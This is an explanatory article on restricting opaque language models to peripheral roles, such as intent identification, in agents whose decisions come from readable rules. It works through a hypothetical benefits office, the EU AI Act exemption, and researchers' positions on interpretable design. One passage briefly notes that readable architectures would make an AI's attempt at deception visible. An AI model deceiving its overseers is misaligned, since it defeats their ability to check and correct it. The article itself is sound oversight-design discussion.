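# Restricting opaque models to peripheral roles in AI agents with interpretable decision-making

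## Opaque and interpretable parts of an agent

An AI agent is software that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Many agents have several parts, some much easier to understand than others. A person can work through a table of rules by hand, but nobody can follow the billions of numerical operations that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses to turn input into output. Some designers therefore give the language model only a supporting role, usually working out what the user wants, and leave the choice of action to the part that people can follow.

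Wahde and Virgolin (2021) proposed this division in *The five Is*, a position paper on conversational software. They accepted an opaque model for identifying a user's intent but rejected one in any part of the agent that makes decisions. The opaque part's output may still influence the decision, so they asked for research on how to identify and minimise that risk.

Computer scientists have never agreed on one definition of an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists seven, starting with the textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a definition broad enough to include a thermostat. It counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a stricter definition, reprinted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), under which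 an agent works without direct intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes in good time and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. Some recent definitions go further and require a language model to do the planning, which would exclude most of the designs discussed here. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a more useful definition, in which an agent is a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment. This definition treats the whole system as the agent, so one can ask which part of it chooses the action.

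### Readable models and explained models

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose calculation they cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can be opaque because its calculation is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, including language models, are usually opaque because of their complexity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion adjustable numbers. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is opaque because of secrecy. It uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret the model if the company published it.

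A model is interpretable if a person can read it and work out its output by hand. Rudin's example, which also predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, has three rules. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A learning algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, and their error rates on that data are similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant could see which rule led to the prediction, though that doesn't settle whether courts should use such rules.

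Interpretable parts can do more than apply short lists of rules. Wahde and Virgolin want designers to build the decision-making part from "interpretable primitives", small operations such as sorting a list or comparing two values, each of which a person can understand at a glance. When asked for the second largest city in France, their sample program finds all French cities in its database, sorts them in ascending order of population, takes the second element and returns its name. Read literally, this program returns the second smallest city, because ascending order puts the smallest first. The error shows the value of readability, because anyone who reads the four lines carefully can find it and fix it by changing one word, whereas a neural network with the same fault would have no line to correct.

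Rules become harder to read as their number grows, though. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* summarises the common view that logical rules are easier to inspect than statistical models, then raises the question of whether this still holds at 100,000 rules. Probably nobody could hold that many in mind. Whether a set of rules is interpretable therefore depends on the particular rules and their length, and a rule table can stop being interpretable as its owners add exceptions.

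People often seek the same benefit by keeping the opaque model and building a second, simpler model to explain it, an approach called post-hoc explanation. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (2023) uses "interpretability" for both this approach and models that people can read directly, and "transparency" for the directly readable models, while Rudin uses "interpretable" only for the directly readable ones. People who read a directly readable model see the calculation that produces the output, whereas a post-hoc explanation is a different calculation that mostly gives the same answers. Rudin observes that if the explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original.

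An explanatory model can agree almost perfectly with the model it explains and still give the wrong reason for a prediction. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but make no explicit use of race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, an explanatory model could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule about race, and a defendant would then hear a reason that played no part in the calculation. An agent's decision step therefore counts as interpretable only if people can read it directly, and it remains opaque if they must rely on a second model's explanation.

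### Where intent identification comes from

The job that designers now give to language models originated in earlier programs that hold a conversation to complete a task, such as booking a flight. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the dominant pattern to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. GUS introduced the frame, which works like a paper form for one kind of task, with blanks called slots. A flight booking has slots for the origin, the destination and the date, and each slot accepts only certain values, such as a city for the origin. Early commercial systems of this type asked questions until every slot had a value, then queried a database and reported the result. The pattern dominated industry for over thirty years, and around 2010 it spread to phones with assistants such as Apple's Siri.

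A program with several forms must first identify the user's intent, the general task the user is trying to accomplish, to choose which form to fill in. For example, a system might extract the intent SHOW-FLIGHTS from "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday", along with slots for the two cities, the day and the time of day.

AT&T, the American telephone company, faced a harder version of this problem. Its callers heard the greeting "How may I help you?" and answered however they liked. Gorin (1996), in *Processing of Semantic Information in Fluently Spoken Language*, worked with a database of more than 10,000 such exchanges. The callers used nearly 4,000 different words, but most of them wanted one of 15 services. The first stage of the system therefore only had to determine which service the caller wanted, so the call could go to an automated subsystem or a suitable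 employee. Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues, in *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*, describe the aim as extracting a fairly small number of actions from the speech of people with no training in what the system can do.

Gorin's program searched for phrases that indicated what a caller wanted. If a caller said "a wrong number", the probability that he wanted a credit on his bill was 0.98; "long distance" by itself gave only 0.55. The method missed callers who used unusual wording, such as one who said of his wife, "I misread her handwriting". Gorin also saw that the two possible mistakes were not equally serious. Missing a credit request lost the company a chance to automate the call, while detecting one that the caller had not made sent the call to the wrong place.

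Work like this led to a standard architecture with three components. The first, language understanding, turns the user's words into an intent and slots. The second, the dialogue manager, uses the current state of the conversation to choose the next action; *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) calls it the central component. The third puts the result into words. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, give an example from Rasa, a company that makes software for building chatbots. A user writes "I need a taxi to the station". The understanding component assigns the intent "book taxi" and extracts the destination. The dialogue manager then starts a booking and asks for the time and the pick-up point, without having to process the sentence itself.

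Both components started out readable. An early-style rule for setting an alarm looks for "wake me up", "set an alarm" and a few variants. Machine learning then replaced such rules in language understanding, because people have too many ways of saying the same thing to list. Dialogue management changed more slowly. *Enhancing Pipeline-Based Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) still found handcrafted rules in the dialogue managers of most commercial platforms, including Google's Dialogflow and IBM's Watson. The split between opaque and readable parts therefore came to match a split between components that engineers had made for other reasons. Wahde and Virgolin themselves attribute the older systems' transparency mostly to hand-coding and limited abilities.

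The line between understanding and deciding can also disappear. *Conversational Agents*, a second paper by Wahde and Virgolin (2022), describes systems in which neural networks handle every stage and depend on one another, so the stages blur. A designer who wants a readable decision step has to deliberately separate it from the understanding step, usually with a label set, a fixed list of outputs that the understanding component may pass on. In conventional systems, the designer writes this list in advance. *NeMo Guardrails*, by Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), presents a toolkit from the chip maker Nvidia that instead lets a language model describe each message in its own words. The developer's examples guide those descriptions, but no list limits them.

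The drawback of a fixed list of intents is that it consists of the office's or the company's tasks, while people describe their situation. Bocklisch and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who writes "I lost my wallet", which might call for blocking a card or replacing it. They add that a conventional system assigns a message to the same intent regardless of what came before it in the conversation, and that translating a message into an intent often discards useful information.

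### A benefits office's assistant

A hypothetical benefits office receives more messages than its staff can sort. Its assistant passes each message to a language model, the intent identifier, which must return one of eight labels: new claim, appeal, change of circumstances, general question, payment enquiry, document submission, complaint, or withdrawal of a claim. It may also fill slots such as a date or an amount. The office rents the model from a supplier, so it is opaque in both of Rudin's senses.

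After that the language model has no further part in the matter. A rule table, which the office publishes, determines what happens next. These are five of its rows:

| Label | What the case record shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A decision with the date in the slot, at most 30 days before the message arrived | Register the appeal and send it to a reviewing officer |
| Appeal | A decision with the date in the slot, more than 30 days before the message arrived | Refuse to register the appeal and write to the claimant with the reason |
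| Change of circumstances | A benefit in payment | Open a reassessment and ask for evidence |
| New claim | No open claim for the same benefit | Open a claim and send the form |
| General question | Anything | Send the standard information page and leave the case as it is |

The case record is everything the table uses apart from the language model's output. It includes the office's past decisions with their dates, the benefits in payment and the day on which the message arrived. Two lines describe the whole pipeline:

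label = f(message)

decision = g(label, case record)

Here f is the intent identifier, g is the rule table, and "label" includes the slots. Only g is human-readable. If f is a language model that picks its words partly at random, it can return different labels for the same message on different runs, so f(message) means the label returned on the run in question.

Suppose a claimant writes on 20 March: "Your letter of 3 March says you are stopping my housing payment. You have my rent wrong and I want someone to look at this again." The model correctly labels this an appeal and puts 3 March in the date slot, although she never uses the word "appeal". The case record shows that the office issued a decision on 3 March and that her message arrived 17 days later, before the limit of 2 April, so the first row of the table applies. The office registers the appeal, passes it to a reviewing officer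 and sends the claimant a standard letter saying so. If she or her adviser later asks why the office did this, a clerk can point to the row and count the days.

Combining the two lines gives decision = g(f(message), case record). The claimant's message affects the table's output only through f. Two people with identical case records who receive the same label and slots get the same decision, however differently they wrote. g cannot use anything in a message that f leaves out.

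An error in f can lead to the wrong action even if g is flawless. Suppose lawyers have checked every row of the table against the legislation and found no mistake. If the model had labelled the same message a general question, the table would still have sent the claimant an information page, as its last row requires, while her 30 days continued to run.

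## What makes a role peripheral

The language model in the benefits office only reads and labels messages, but a wrong label can cause a claimant to lose her appeal. Calling its role "supporting" therefore doesn't establish that it is peripheral. "Peripheral" needs a definition that an outsider can apply to an agent without relying on its designers' description.

A component has a peripheral role if its output has little effect on which action the agent chooses, if the designers have bounded that effect, or if somebody can check the output before the agent acts on it. The definition applies to a component's role in a particular agent, so the same language model can be peripheral in one agent and central in another.

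If the decision step is readable, one can state the effect exactly. Write Y for the set of outputs that the opaque component may pass on, c for the case record and g for the decision step. The reachable decisions for that record are

R(c) = { g(y, c) : y in Y }

or, in words, every decision that g produces for some permitted output while the record stays the same. To find them, a person runs the rule table once for each permitted output. Nobody has to look inside the opaque model, and the answer is the same whether the model is usually right or usually wrong.

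The claimant who wrote on 20 March about the decision of 3 March might also have an older decision of 10 January on her record and still be receiving housing benefit. If the model returns "appeal" with the date 3 March, the office registers her appeal. If it returns "appeal" with 10 January, the office refuses the appeal because that decision is more than 30 days old. "Change of circumstances" opens a reassessment, and "general question" gets her an information page. The table's row for "withdrawal of a claim" might end her payments. R(c) then has at least five members, ranging from the appeal she asked for to the end of her housing benefit.

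A second opaque model could choose between "Dear Ms" and a first name in the reply. The rule table never uses this model's output, so R(c) has only one member for every record, and the role is peripheral by any standard.

### Position, size, name and effect

People call a component peripheral because it has little effect on the outcome, comes early in the pipeline, or is small, or because its designers call it support. Only the first reason matters directly for safety.

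A component that runs early often has more influence, because every later step works with its output. Someone might catch an early error at any of those later steps, but only if the step has access to the original message, and the office's rule table doesn't.

A model's size, measured in parameters, has no bearing on its influence, since a spam filter thousands of times smaller than a language model can still stop an appeal from reaching the office. The number of possible outputs is a more informative measure of size, because a component with eight outputs can lead to at most eight different decisions. But even a component that can only answer yes or no can determine whether somebody keeps her home.

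A role's name is a poor guide too. *Large Language Models for Explainable Decisions in Dynamic Digital Twins* (Zhang, Vergara-Marcillo and colleagues, 2024) classifies the roles of language models by who makes the decision. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system, kept up to date with live data, and the decision-maker can be the twin, a human, the language model or a combination. Asking who decides is a sensible start, but it doesn't establish how much influence the language model has. When a human decides, the language model explains the state of the system to her, translates her instructions into commands, reports simulation results and may suggest alternatives. She has the final say, but she relies largely on the model's descriptions to understand the system.

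In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with the help of language models and found 17 recurring patterns in how designers divide roles between people and models. They then tried different patterns for diagnosing real clinical cases and found that the choice of pattern could change both the model's outputs and the resulting decisions. Their review left out agents that act without a human, so the 17 patterns don't cover an assistant like the benefits office's, where a rule table decides alone.

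A model can have little effect on average and still have a serious effect in a few cases. If the office receives 10,000 messages a month and any plausible label leads to the same standard reply for 9,900 of them, the model's average effect is tiny, but the other 100 people may each have an appeal at stake. A safety assessment should consider the worst decision the model's output could lead to for each record, and the chance that somebody stops or reverses it.

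A model can have a great deal of influence without doing harm, as a perfectly accurate intent identifier would. But the more influence a model has, the more harm its errors can do, so designers have reason to limit an opaque model's influence when they can't predict which messages it will get wrong.

### Four tests

The most basic test is whether changing the component's output changes the decision. If the decision step is readable, we can test this by computing R(c) for a range of records. If every R(c) has one member, the role is peripheral and no further test is necessary. If a human makes the decision, we can't compute the answer and have to run an experiment that shows different outputs to different officials. Larger agents with many parts need more elaborate measurements.

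Another useful measure is the number of different outputs the model can produce. Eight labels carry three bits of information, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the model can also pass on any date from the past year, there are 2,920 combinations, or about 11.5 bits. A free-text slot of 200 characters allows 27^200 different texts, or about 951 bits, even if it accepts only letters and spaces, and the claimant's whole message would fit into it. The number of outputs is an upper limit on the number of reachable decisions, but often a loose one, since only two of the 365 dates match a decision in the claimant's record. A person can also review every possible output if the list is short.

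A third test is whether someone can check the output before it takes effect. The checker has to see both the output and the material it came from, and needs some way to tell whether the output is right. A claimant who reads "You are appealing against our decision of 3 March" can say at once whether that is right, because she knows what she wants. A clerk who sees the label "general question" but not the message has no reason to object to the label. An official who sees a 70% probability that a claimant will repay a debt has nothing to compare it with.

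The last test is whether the office can undo the effect. It can close a reassessment it opened by mistake, but a missed appeal deadline may be final. Even a reversible error becomes permanent if nobody is in a position to notice it in time. A claimant who receives an information page may well think the office is considering her appeal, and by the time she asks, the 2 April deadline has passed.

If a model's output can change the decision, its role is peripheral only if the worst decision it can cause is minor, a working check comes first, or someone would notice the error and could easily reverse it. Limiting the model to a short list of outputs is never enough by itself. The assistant described so far fails this standard. The office has written readable rules for what follows from each label, but nobody confirms the label, and a wrong one can make a claimant permanently lose a right.

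### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to eight jobs that designers commonly give to opaque models.

| Job of the opaque model | Can its output change the decision? | Possible outputs | Check beforehand | Undoing the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying intent | Yes | A short list, plus slots | Easy if the user confirms the reading | Depends on the row |
| Transcribing speech | Yes, through later steps | Practically unlimited | Possible against the recording | Depends on the later steps |
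| Retrieving documents | Yes | Any selection from the collection | Easy for what it returns, hard for what it misses | Possible once someone finds the missing document |
| Ranking options | Yes, if the top places get more attention | Every order of the options | Partial | Usually possible until the choice is final |
| Scoring a person | Yes, especially near a threshold | One number | Rarely possible | Often impossible |
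| Predicting consequences for a written planner | Yes | A set of numbers for each action | Partial, from its past record | Depends on the action |
| Wording the explanation | No, but it can affect what the person does next | Practically unlimited | Easy against the rule | A corrected letter, if it arrives in time |
| Writing the rules beforehand | Yes, in every case | Any set of rules | Possible, with no time pressure | New rules, though old decisions need reopening |

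A transcription model can reverse a request by dropping one word. If a caller says "I do not want to withdraw my claim" and the transcript omits "not", every later step works from the opposite of what she said. How often speech recognition makes such mistakes, and for which speakers, has to be measured. Transcription is peripheral if the office taking the call keeps the recording and reads serious requests back to the caller. Otherwise the transcription model has as much influence as whatever reads the transcript.

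Retrieval is hard to check for omissions. When a search model returns ten documents out of 1,000, an official can see that one of the ten is irrelevant, but can't see that a medical report is missing unless she already knows it exists. If the office instead fetches every document under the claimant's reference number, ordinary software can do the job and no opaque model has to select documents.

Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders, but if an agent always takes the first option, only ten outcomes are possible. When a person chooses, the ranking's influence depends on how far down the list she reads. She will probably read all of a list of five, but if she has 500 job applications and time for only 30, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 470.

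Scoring people is a central role, even though each score is a single number, because the score can settle a case and is hard to check. Suppose the office refuses anyone who scores below 60 out of 100. One more point would change the outcome for someone at 59, while 20 more would make no difference to someone at ten. The average influence of a point can therefore be small even though the score settles every case. Nobody can check the score when it arrives, because the event it predicts hasn't happened yet. If the office acts on the prediction, for instance by refusing an advance payment, it may never learn whether the claimant would have repaid. Scoring is still a central role when an official signs each decision but routinely follows the score.

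A world model predicts what will follow from each possible action, and a planner then chooses the action with the best predicted result. Zhang and colleagues describe a planner with a readable rule for sending drones to inspect crops. For each drone, it adds the time left on the current task, the flying time and the inspection time. It excludes drones whose predicted remaining battery is too low, then sends the one with the shortest total. In their example, simple formulas supply the times. If a neural network supplied them instead, the rule would be just as readable, but the network would largely determine which drone goes. If the correct totals were nine and 11 minutes, for example, overestimating the first by three minutes would make the planner send the second drone. A readable planner therefore doesn't make the predictive model peripheral. Written limits on which actions the planner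 may consider do reduce the model's influence, and people can compare its past predictions with what happened.

The same study used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, to explain the planner's choices. In one scenario, it correctly explained that the planner had passed over the fastest drone because of its battery. In the other, the planner had chosen a busy drone because an idle one would have taken longer overall. One of the model's answers included the reason that the other drones took longer "or are busy". But the planner's rule doesn't disqualify busy drones, and the chosen drone was itself busy. The demonstration covered two scenarios and had no systematic validation, so it can't establish how common such errors are.

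A false reason does not change the decision, but it can still do damage afterwards. Suppose the office refuses an appeal because it came after the 30-day limit, and a language model writes that the office has no record of the original decision. The claimant would probably send a copy of the decision letter when she should be arguing about dates. The wording is peripheral to the decision, yet it can determine whether she contests it successfully. The office's standard letters avoid this problem but are duller to read.

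An opaque model that writes the agent's rules but plays no part in running them is in some ways the opposite case. It influences every decision the agent makes, but the rules don't change while lawyers review them, and no claimant is waiting for a decision. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests came from a learning algorithm, and people can judge them without knowing how the algorithm works. The model's role is peripheral if reviewers actually read the rules and can reject them. With 100,000 rules, they would have to settle for reading a sample, and the model would be central again.

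### The exemption in the EU AI Act

European law makes a similar distinction. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as testing, risk management and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that legislators kept this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026.

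The exemption applies if the provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system, intends it for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- a preparatory task for an assessment

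The fullest interpretation so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Drawing on recital 53 in the Act's introductory text, the Commission explains that a system has no material influence if it doesn't affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a human or automated decision. This is close to asking whether changing the system's output would change the decision.

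The recital's examples of narrow procedural tasks are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. An intent identifier fits the first two almost exactly. The Commission adds the examples of a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for and one that files visa documents into fixed folders such as "identity documents". The exemption doesn't cover scores, rankings or categories that involve a value judgement, such as "useful" and "less useful". The visa system would also lose the exemption if it hid documents or suggested next steps.

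A preparatory task comes before the assessment and must have very little potential impact on it. The recital's examples include indexing and searching. The European Commission would probably exempt a tool that shows an official the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a decision on public benefits. It wouldn't exempt one that recommends an outcome in a particular case, because it regards such a recommendation as decisive even when a human makes the final decision. The engineering analysis leads to the same conclusion.

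A system that profiles people gets no exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting messages by what people ask for probably isn't profiling, because a label such as "appeal" describes the request. If the office added the label "probably dishonest", the model would be evaluating the claimant, and the system would lose the exemption regardless of how the rule table used the label.

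The draft's provisions on what the European Commission calls split architectures matter most for agents that combine opaque and readable parts. If several AI systems work together and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as one system, and a module that would be exempt alone loses its exemption. The Commission expressly includes agentic systems and says the aim is to prevent circumvention by design. A procedural or preparatory component remains eligible for the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't supply outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case.

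This probably rules out the exemption for the benefits office, assuming that handling appeals and reassessments counts as evaluating eligibility. The intent identifier by itself resembles the recital's document sorter, but in the assistant its label selects the row of the rule table under which the office may refuse to register an appeal. The office could object that a handwritten rule table isn't an AI system, so there is only one AI system and nothing to combine. The claim about the rule table has some support, because the European Commission accepts that not every automated decision-making system meets the Act's definition of AI. The objection still looks weak, since the recital's definition of influence covers automated decisions as well as human ones, and the language model influences this one.

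The guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, over three months after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy, a software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission can also change the four conditions themselves, within limits the Act sets.

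The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said one reason was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that a first standard, on quality management, was published that month and that the rest were still in development. Public authorities have longer to bring existing systems into compliance. If the benefits office starts using its assistant before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

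### Where the legal and engineering tests disagree

The law starts from the provider's intended purpose, while the engineering tests start from what the component's output can do. A supplier may honestly sell a document sorter for clerical use, and a customer may then connect it to a table that refuses appeals. The European Commission points out that, under the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. Still, the provider assesses its own system. To use the exemption, it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Union kept both duties in 2026 but shortened the registration form. Nobody has to compute the reachable decisions before the system goes into service, although authorities can investigate and penalise misclassification.

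Position in the pipeline also matters more in law than in the engineering tests, which do not treat a component as more peripheral because it is further from the final decision. The European Commission decides whether a task is preparatory by its role in the process and its proximity to the final human decision. Searching is among the recital's examples of preparatory work, yet a search tool can change the outcome from several steps away if it fails to return the one relevant medical report.

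The engineering and legal views differ most on human checking. If every claimant had to confirm the label before the office acted on it, the language model would have much less influence, and an engineer might well reclassify its role as peripheral. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls within Annex III, and a provider can't obtain the exemption simply by adding a human. Involvement can at most help to show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, or that it improves finished work. The Commission reasons that human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. It would be odd if meeting that duty released a provider from the rest.

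Article 7 of the Act lists reversibility and the possibility of a human override among the criteria the Commission uses to decide whether to add new uses to Annex III. Neither is a condition for exempting an individual system. Osborne Clarke's text also shows that the Act never counts outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. A lawyer applying Article 7 could not treat a wrongly stopped payment as a small error, as an engineer might, even if the office restored the money within a week.

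A system that profiles people can be peripheral by the engineering tests and still be high-risk in law. Suppose a system on the Annex III list estimates each applicant's reliability for a statistical report, and no decision ever uses the estimate. Changing the estimate would not affect any decision about the applicants, but the system remains high-risk because it profiles them. The rule makes sense if one objects to evaluating people as such, or expects that somebody will eventually use the estimates.

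Finally, a readable decision step does not help a system qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), so an office that writes out its rules must have other reasons for doing so. If the benefits office replaced its rule table with a second neural network, the assistant would be much harder to understand, but the analysis of its influence on claimants would reach the same result. Readability does not keep a system outside the Act either. The European Union's list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify high-risk systems includes expert systems, which usually consist of written rules.

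## The argument for confining opaque models

Designers who write out an agent's decision step do so mainly because they want to know beforehand what the agent will do. The argument for this design has four premises:

1. Nobody can vouch in advance for a decision procedure that nobody can inspect.
2. Designers can write the decision step in readable form at a tolerable cost in performance.
3. They can't do the same for the step that reads free language.
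4. The interface between the two steps preserves what people have established about the decision step.

If all four hold, opaque models should read and readable parts should decide.

Vouching for a procedure means stating what it will and won't do, with reasons an outsider can check. Lawyers can do this for the benefits office's rule table before any claimant uses the assistant, but not for the language model, which the office uses only because nobody could list all the ways people ask for an appeal. If the interface preserves what the lawyers established about the rule table, the office can make promises about the assistant as a whole.

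### Who defends it, and how far they go

Rudin defends the first two premises for models that make predictions about people, such as who will be arrested again. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a companion paper she co-wrote, points out that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. In a high-stakes decision, even one false alarm could be too many. She still accepts the use of opaque models in research to explore data and find out what accuracy is achievable. She also considers a ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The benefits office could probably keep its language model under either rule, as long as no readable program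 sorted the messages equally well.

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his collaborators worry about much more capable agents, and doubt that anyone can write down an objective that such an agent could safely maximise. Their working hypothesis in 2024 was that the core decision algorithm must be hard-coded rather than emerge from training, so that people know its principles in advance and can ideally prove things about it. The agent's knowledge goes into a separate world model. The agent gets an "aspiration", such as a target for the average result, instead of an objective to maximise.

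In one of their examples, an agent should bring home 2.5 apples on average. Apples come in packs of three, and the agent can buy one pack or two. If it takes the bus, it has a two-thirds chance of reaching the market before closing time, so it can achieve any average from two to four apples. The target is a quarter of the way up that range. If the agent reaches the market in time, the range becomes three to six apples, and the new target is a quarter of the way up, at 3.75. The agent meets it by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. The average over the whole trip is then two-thirds of 3.75, which is 2.5.

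Anyone can check these steps by hand. Heitzig's group proved that the method meets every feasible target of this type if the world model is correct. If the bus's true chance of arriving in time were only 50%, the same steps would yield 1.875 apples on average, even though the decision algorithm contained no error.

The programme has since changed course, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the agent an objective, a measure of how much power people have to reach whatever goals they might have. The agent maximises it "softly", favouring better actions without always taking the best one. Five equations, derived partly from axioms, determine what it does. With the setting they recommend, and leaving delays aside, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses,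 each with its own pair of outcomes, she has none. The formula squares the four probabilities of one half, adds the squares to get one, and takes the logarithm, which is zero.

The equations are readable, but their inputs may not be. The agent needs a model of the world and a model of how people with different goals behave, and the two researchers hope to derive the possible goals from what large language models have learned. Opaque models would then do far more than identify intent. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves large-scale estimation and testing to a companion paper. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), proposes using reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning) to approximate the quantities in the equations. If neural networks did the approximating, they would largely determine the agent's choices, just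 as a network that supplied the drone planner's times would largely determine the planner's choices.

In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI company Conjecture proposes building systems that reason roughly as people do, under the slogan "Minimize Magic". "Magic" is any computation that works without anyone understanding how. Conjecture accepts that useful systems will need some magic, but wants developers to use as little as possible and record where and why they use it. It models this on the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark code that lacks the usual memory-safety guarantees as "unsafe". A component may run on a neural network, as long as its outputs follow human reasoning and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Conjecture therefore limits the amount of opacity but does not specify which roles opaque parts may have. It withheld most technical details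 because other companies were racing to build powerful AI, so outsiders can hardly judge whether the plan would work.

Eric Drexler, of the University of Oxford, allows opaque models a much larger role. In his "open agency" model, some AI models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the selected plan in small steps with a schedule and a budget. He stresses that he is dividing up roles, not abilities, so arbitrarily capable models could fill any of them, and an opaque model may help make the choice itself. The plans exist outside the models that wrote them, so they have to be readable, and people can reject one that is poorly explained. Drexler relies on independent checks and small steps, and he could accept the whole scheme while doubting that anyone can write a good decision procedure by hand.

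The proposal for inherently interpretable architectures is the strictest of these views. Its supporters want every module to have a fixed function and compute in a structure people can read directly, such as a graph, where an attempt at deception would also be visible. They would start with a small system they fully understand, enlarge it slightly, predict what it will learn and test the prediction. They would want the part that interprets the world to be readable too, so they do not share the premise that it must stay opaque. They concede that practical obstacles may prevent this, and that human language may be too imprecise for an agent to reason in.

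These five positions support a readable decision step to very different degrees, and only Rudin's comes with much evidence from working models. None is an argument for the exact division in the benefits office, which is closer to what Wahde and Virgolin proposed.

### Testing what nobody can inspect

The premise about vouching is too strong as stated, because people can test a procedure that they can't inspect. Suppose the office tests an opaque decider on 3,000 randomly chosen past cases and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. The office can then vouch for the decider in one sense, by saying with reasonable confidence that it gets fewer than one case in 1,000 wrong, which is a lower error rate than many human officials would achieve.

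But with 10,000 messages a month, a 0.1% error rate still means ten wrong decisions, and testing doesn't show which ones. The measured rate also applies only if future cases resemble past ones. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that, researchers found, had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in the images and described the equipment. A model like this can score well on images from familiar machines and much worse on images from new ones. Readable rules let people check cases that nobody has tested. A lawyer can confirm from the table that it counts 30 days correctly across the end of February before any such claim arrives.

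A more awkward objection is that nobody can inspect the reasoning of human officials either. Conjecture admits that much of human intuition also counts as Magic. It answers that people have long experience of how humans fail and have built laws and institutions around those failures. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend on familiarity, and people could in time become familiar with how opaque models fail.

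A more defensible version of the premise is that testing alone can't establish that a model is reliable in unusual cases or correct in each individual decision. This is enough to support the argument in the case of the benefits office, where each claimant has a right to the correct decision. The argument is less persuasive where only the average result matters, as in choosing which advertisement to show.

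### Rules that people can read and still not understand

A procedure can be readable but too large for anyone to vouch for as a whole. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions. If every path has 20 questions, the tree has 2^20, or 1,048,576, endings. A clerk can follow any single case by answering 20 questions, but would need about ten working years to read all the endings at a minute each.

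*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, distinguishes the size of a model from the length of its calculation for one case. It concludes that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Rudin accepts that a logical model can be large while its explanation of each decision stays small. A small explanation gives a claimant what she needs when she asks why the office refused her appeal, but it doesn't help anyone who has to approve a million endings before the system goes into service.

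Explanations of single decisions can also be incomplete. In an ordered list of rules, a rule applies only if none of the rules above it did. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives a short example in which the rule that applies tests three features, but a full explanation must include a fourth that keeps an earlier rule from applying. If row 900 of a table settles a case, the full reason may involve many of the 899 rows above it. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that rule-based models produced by well-known software toolkits have defects that limit their use as explanations.

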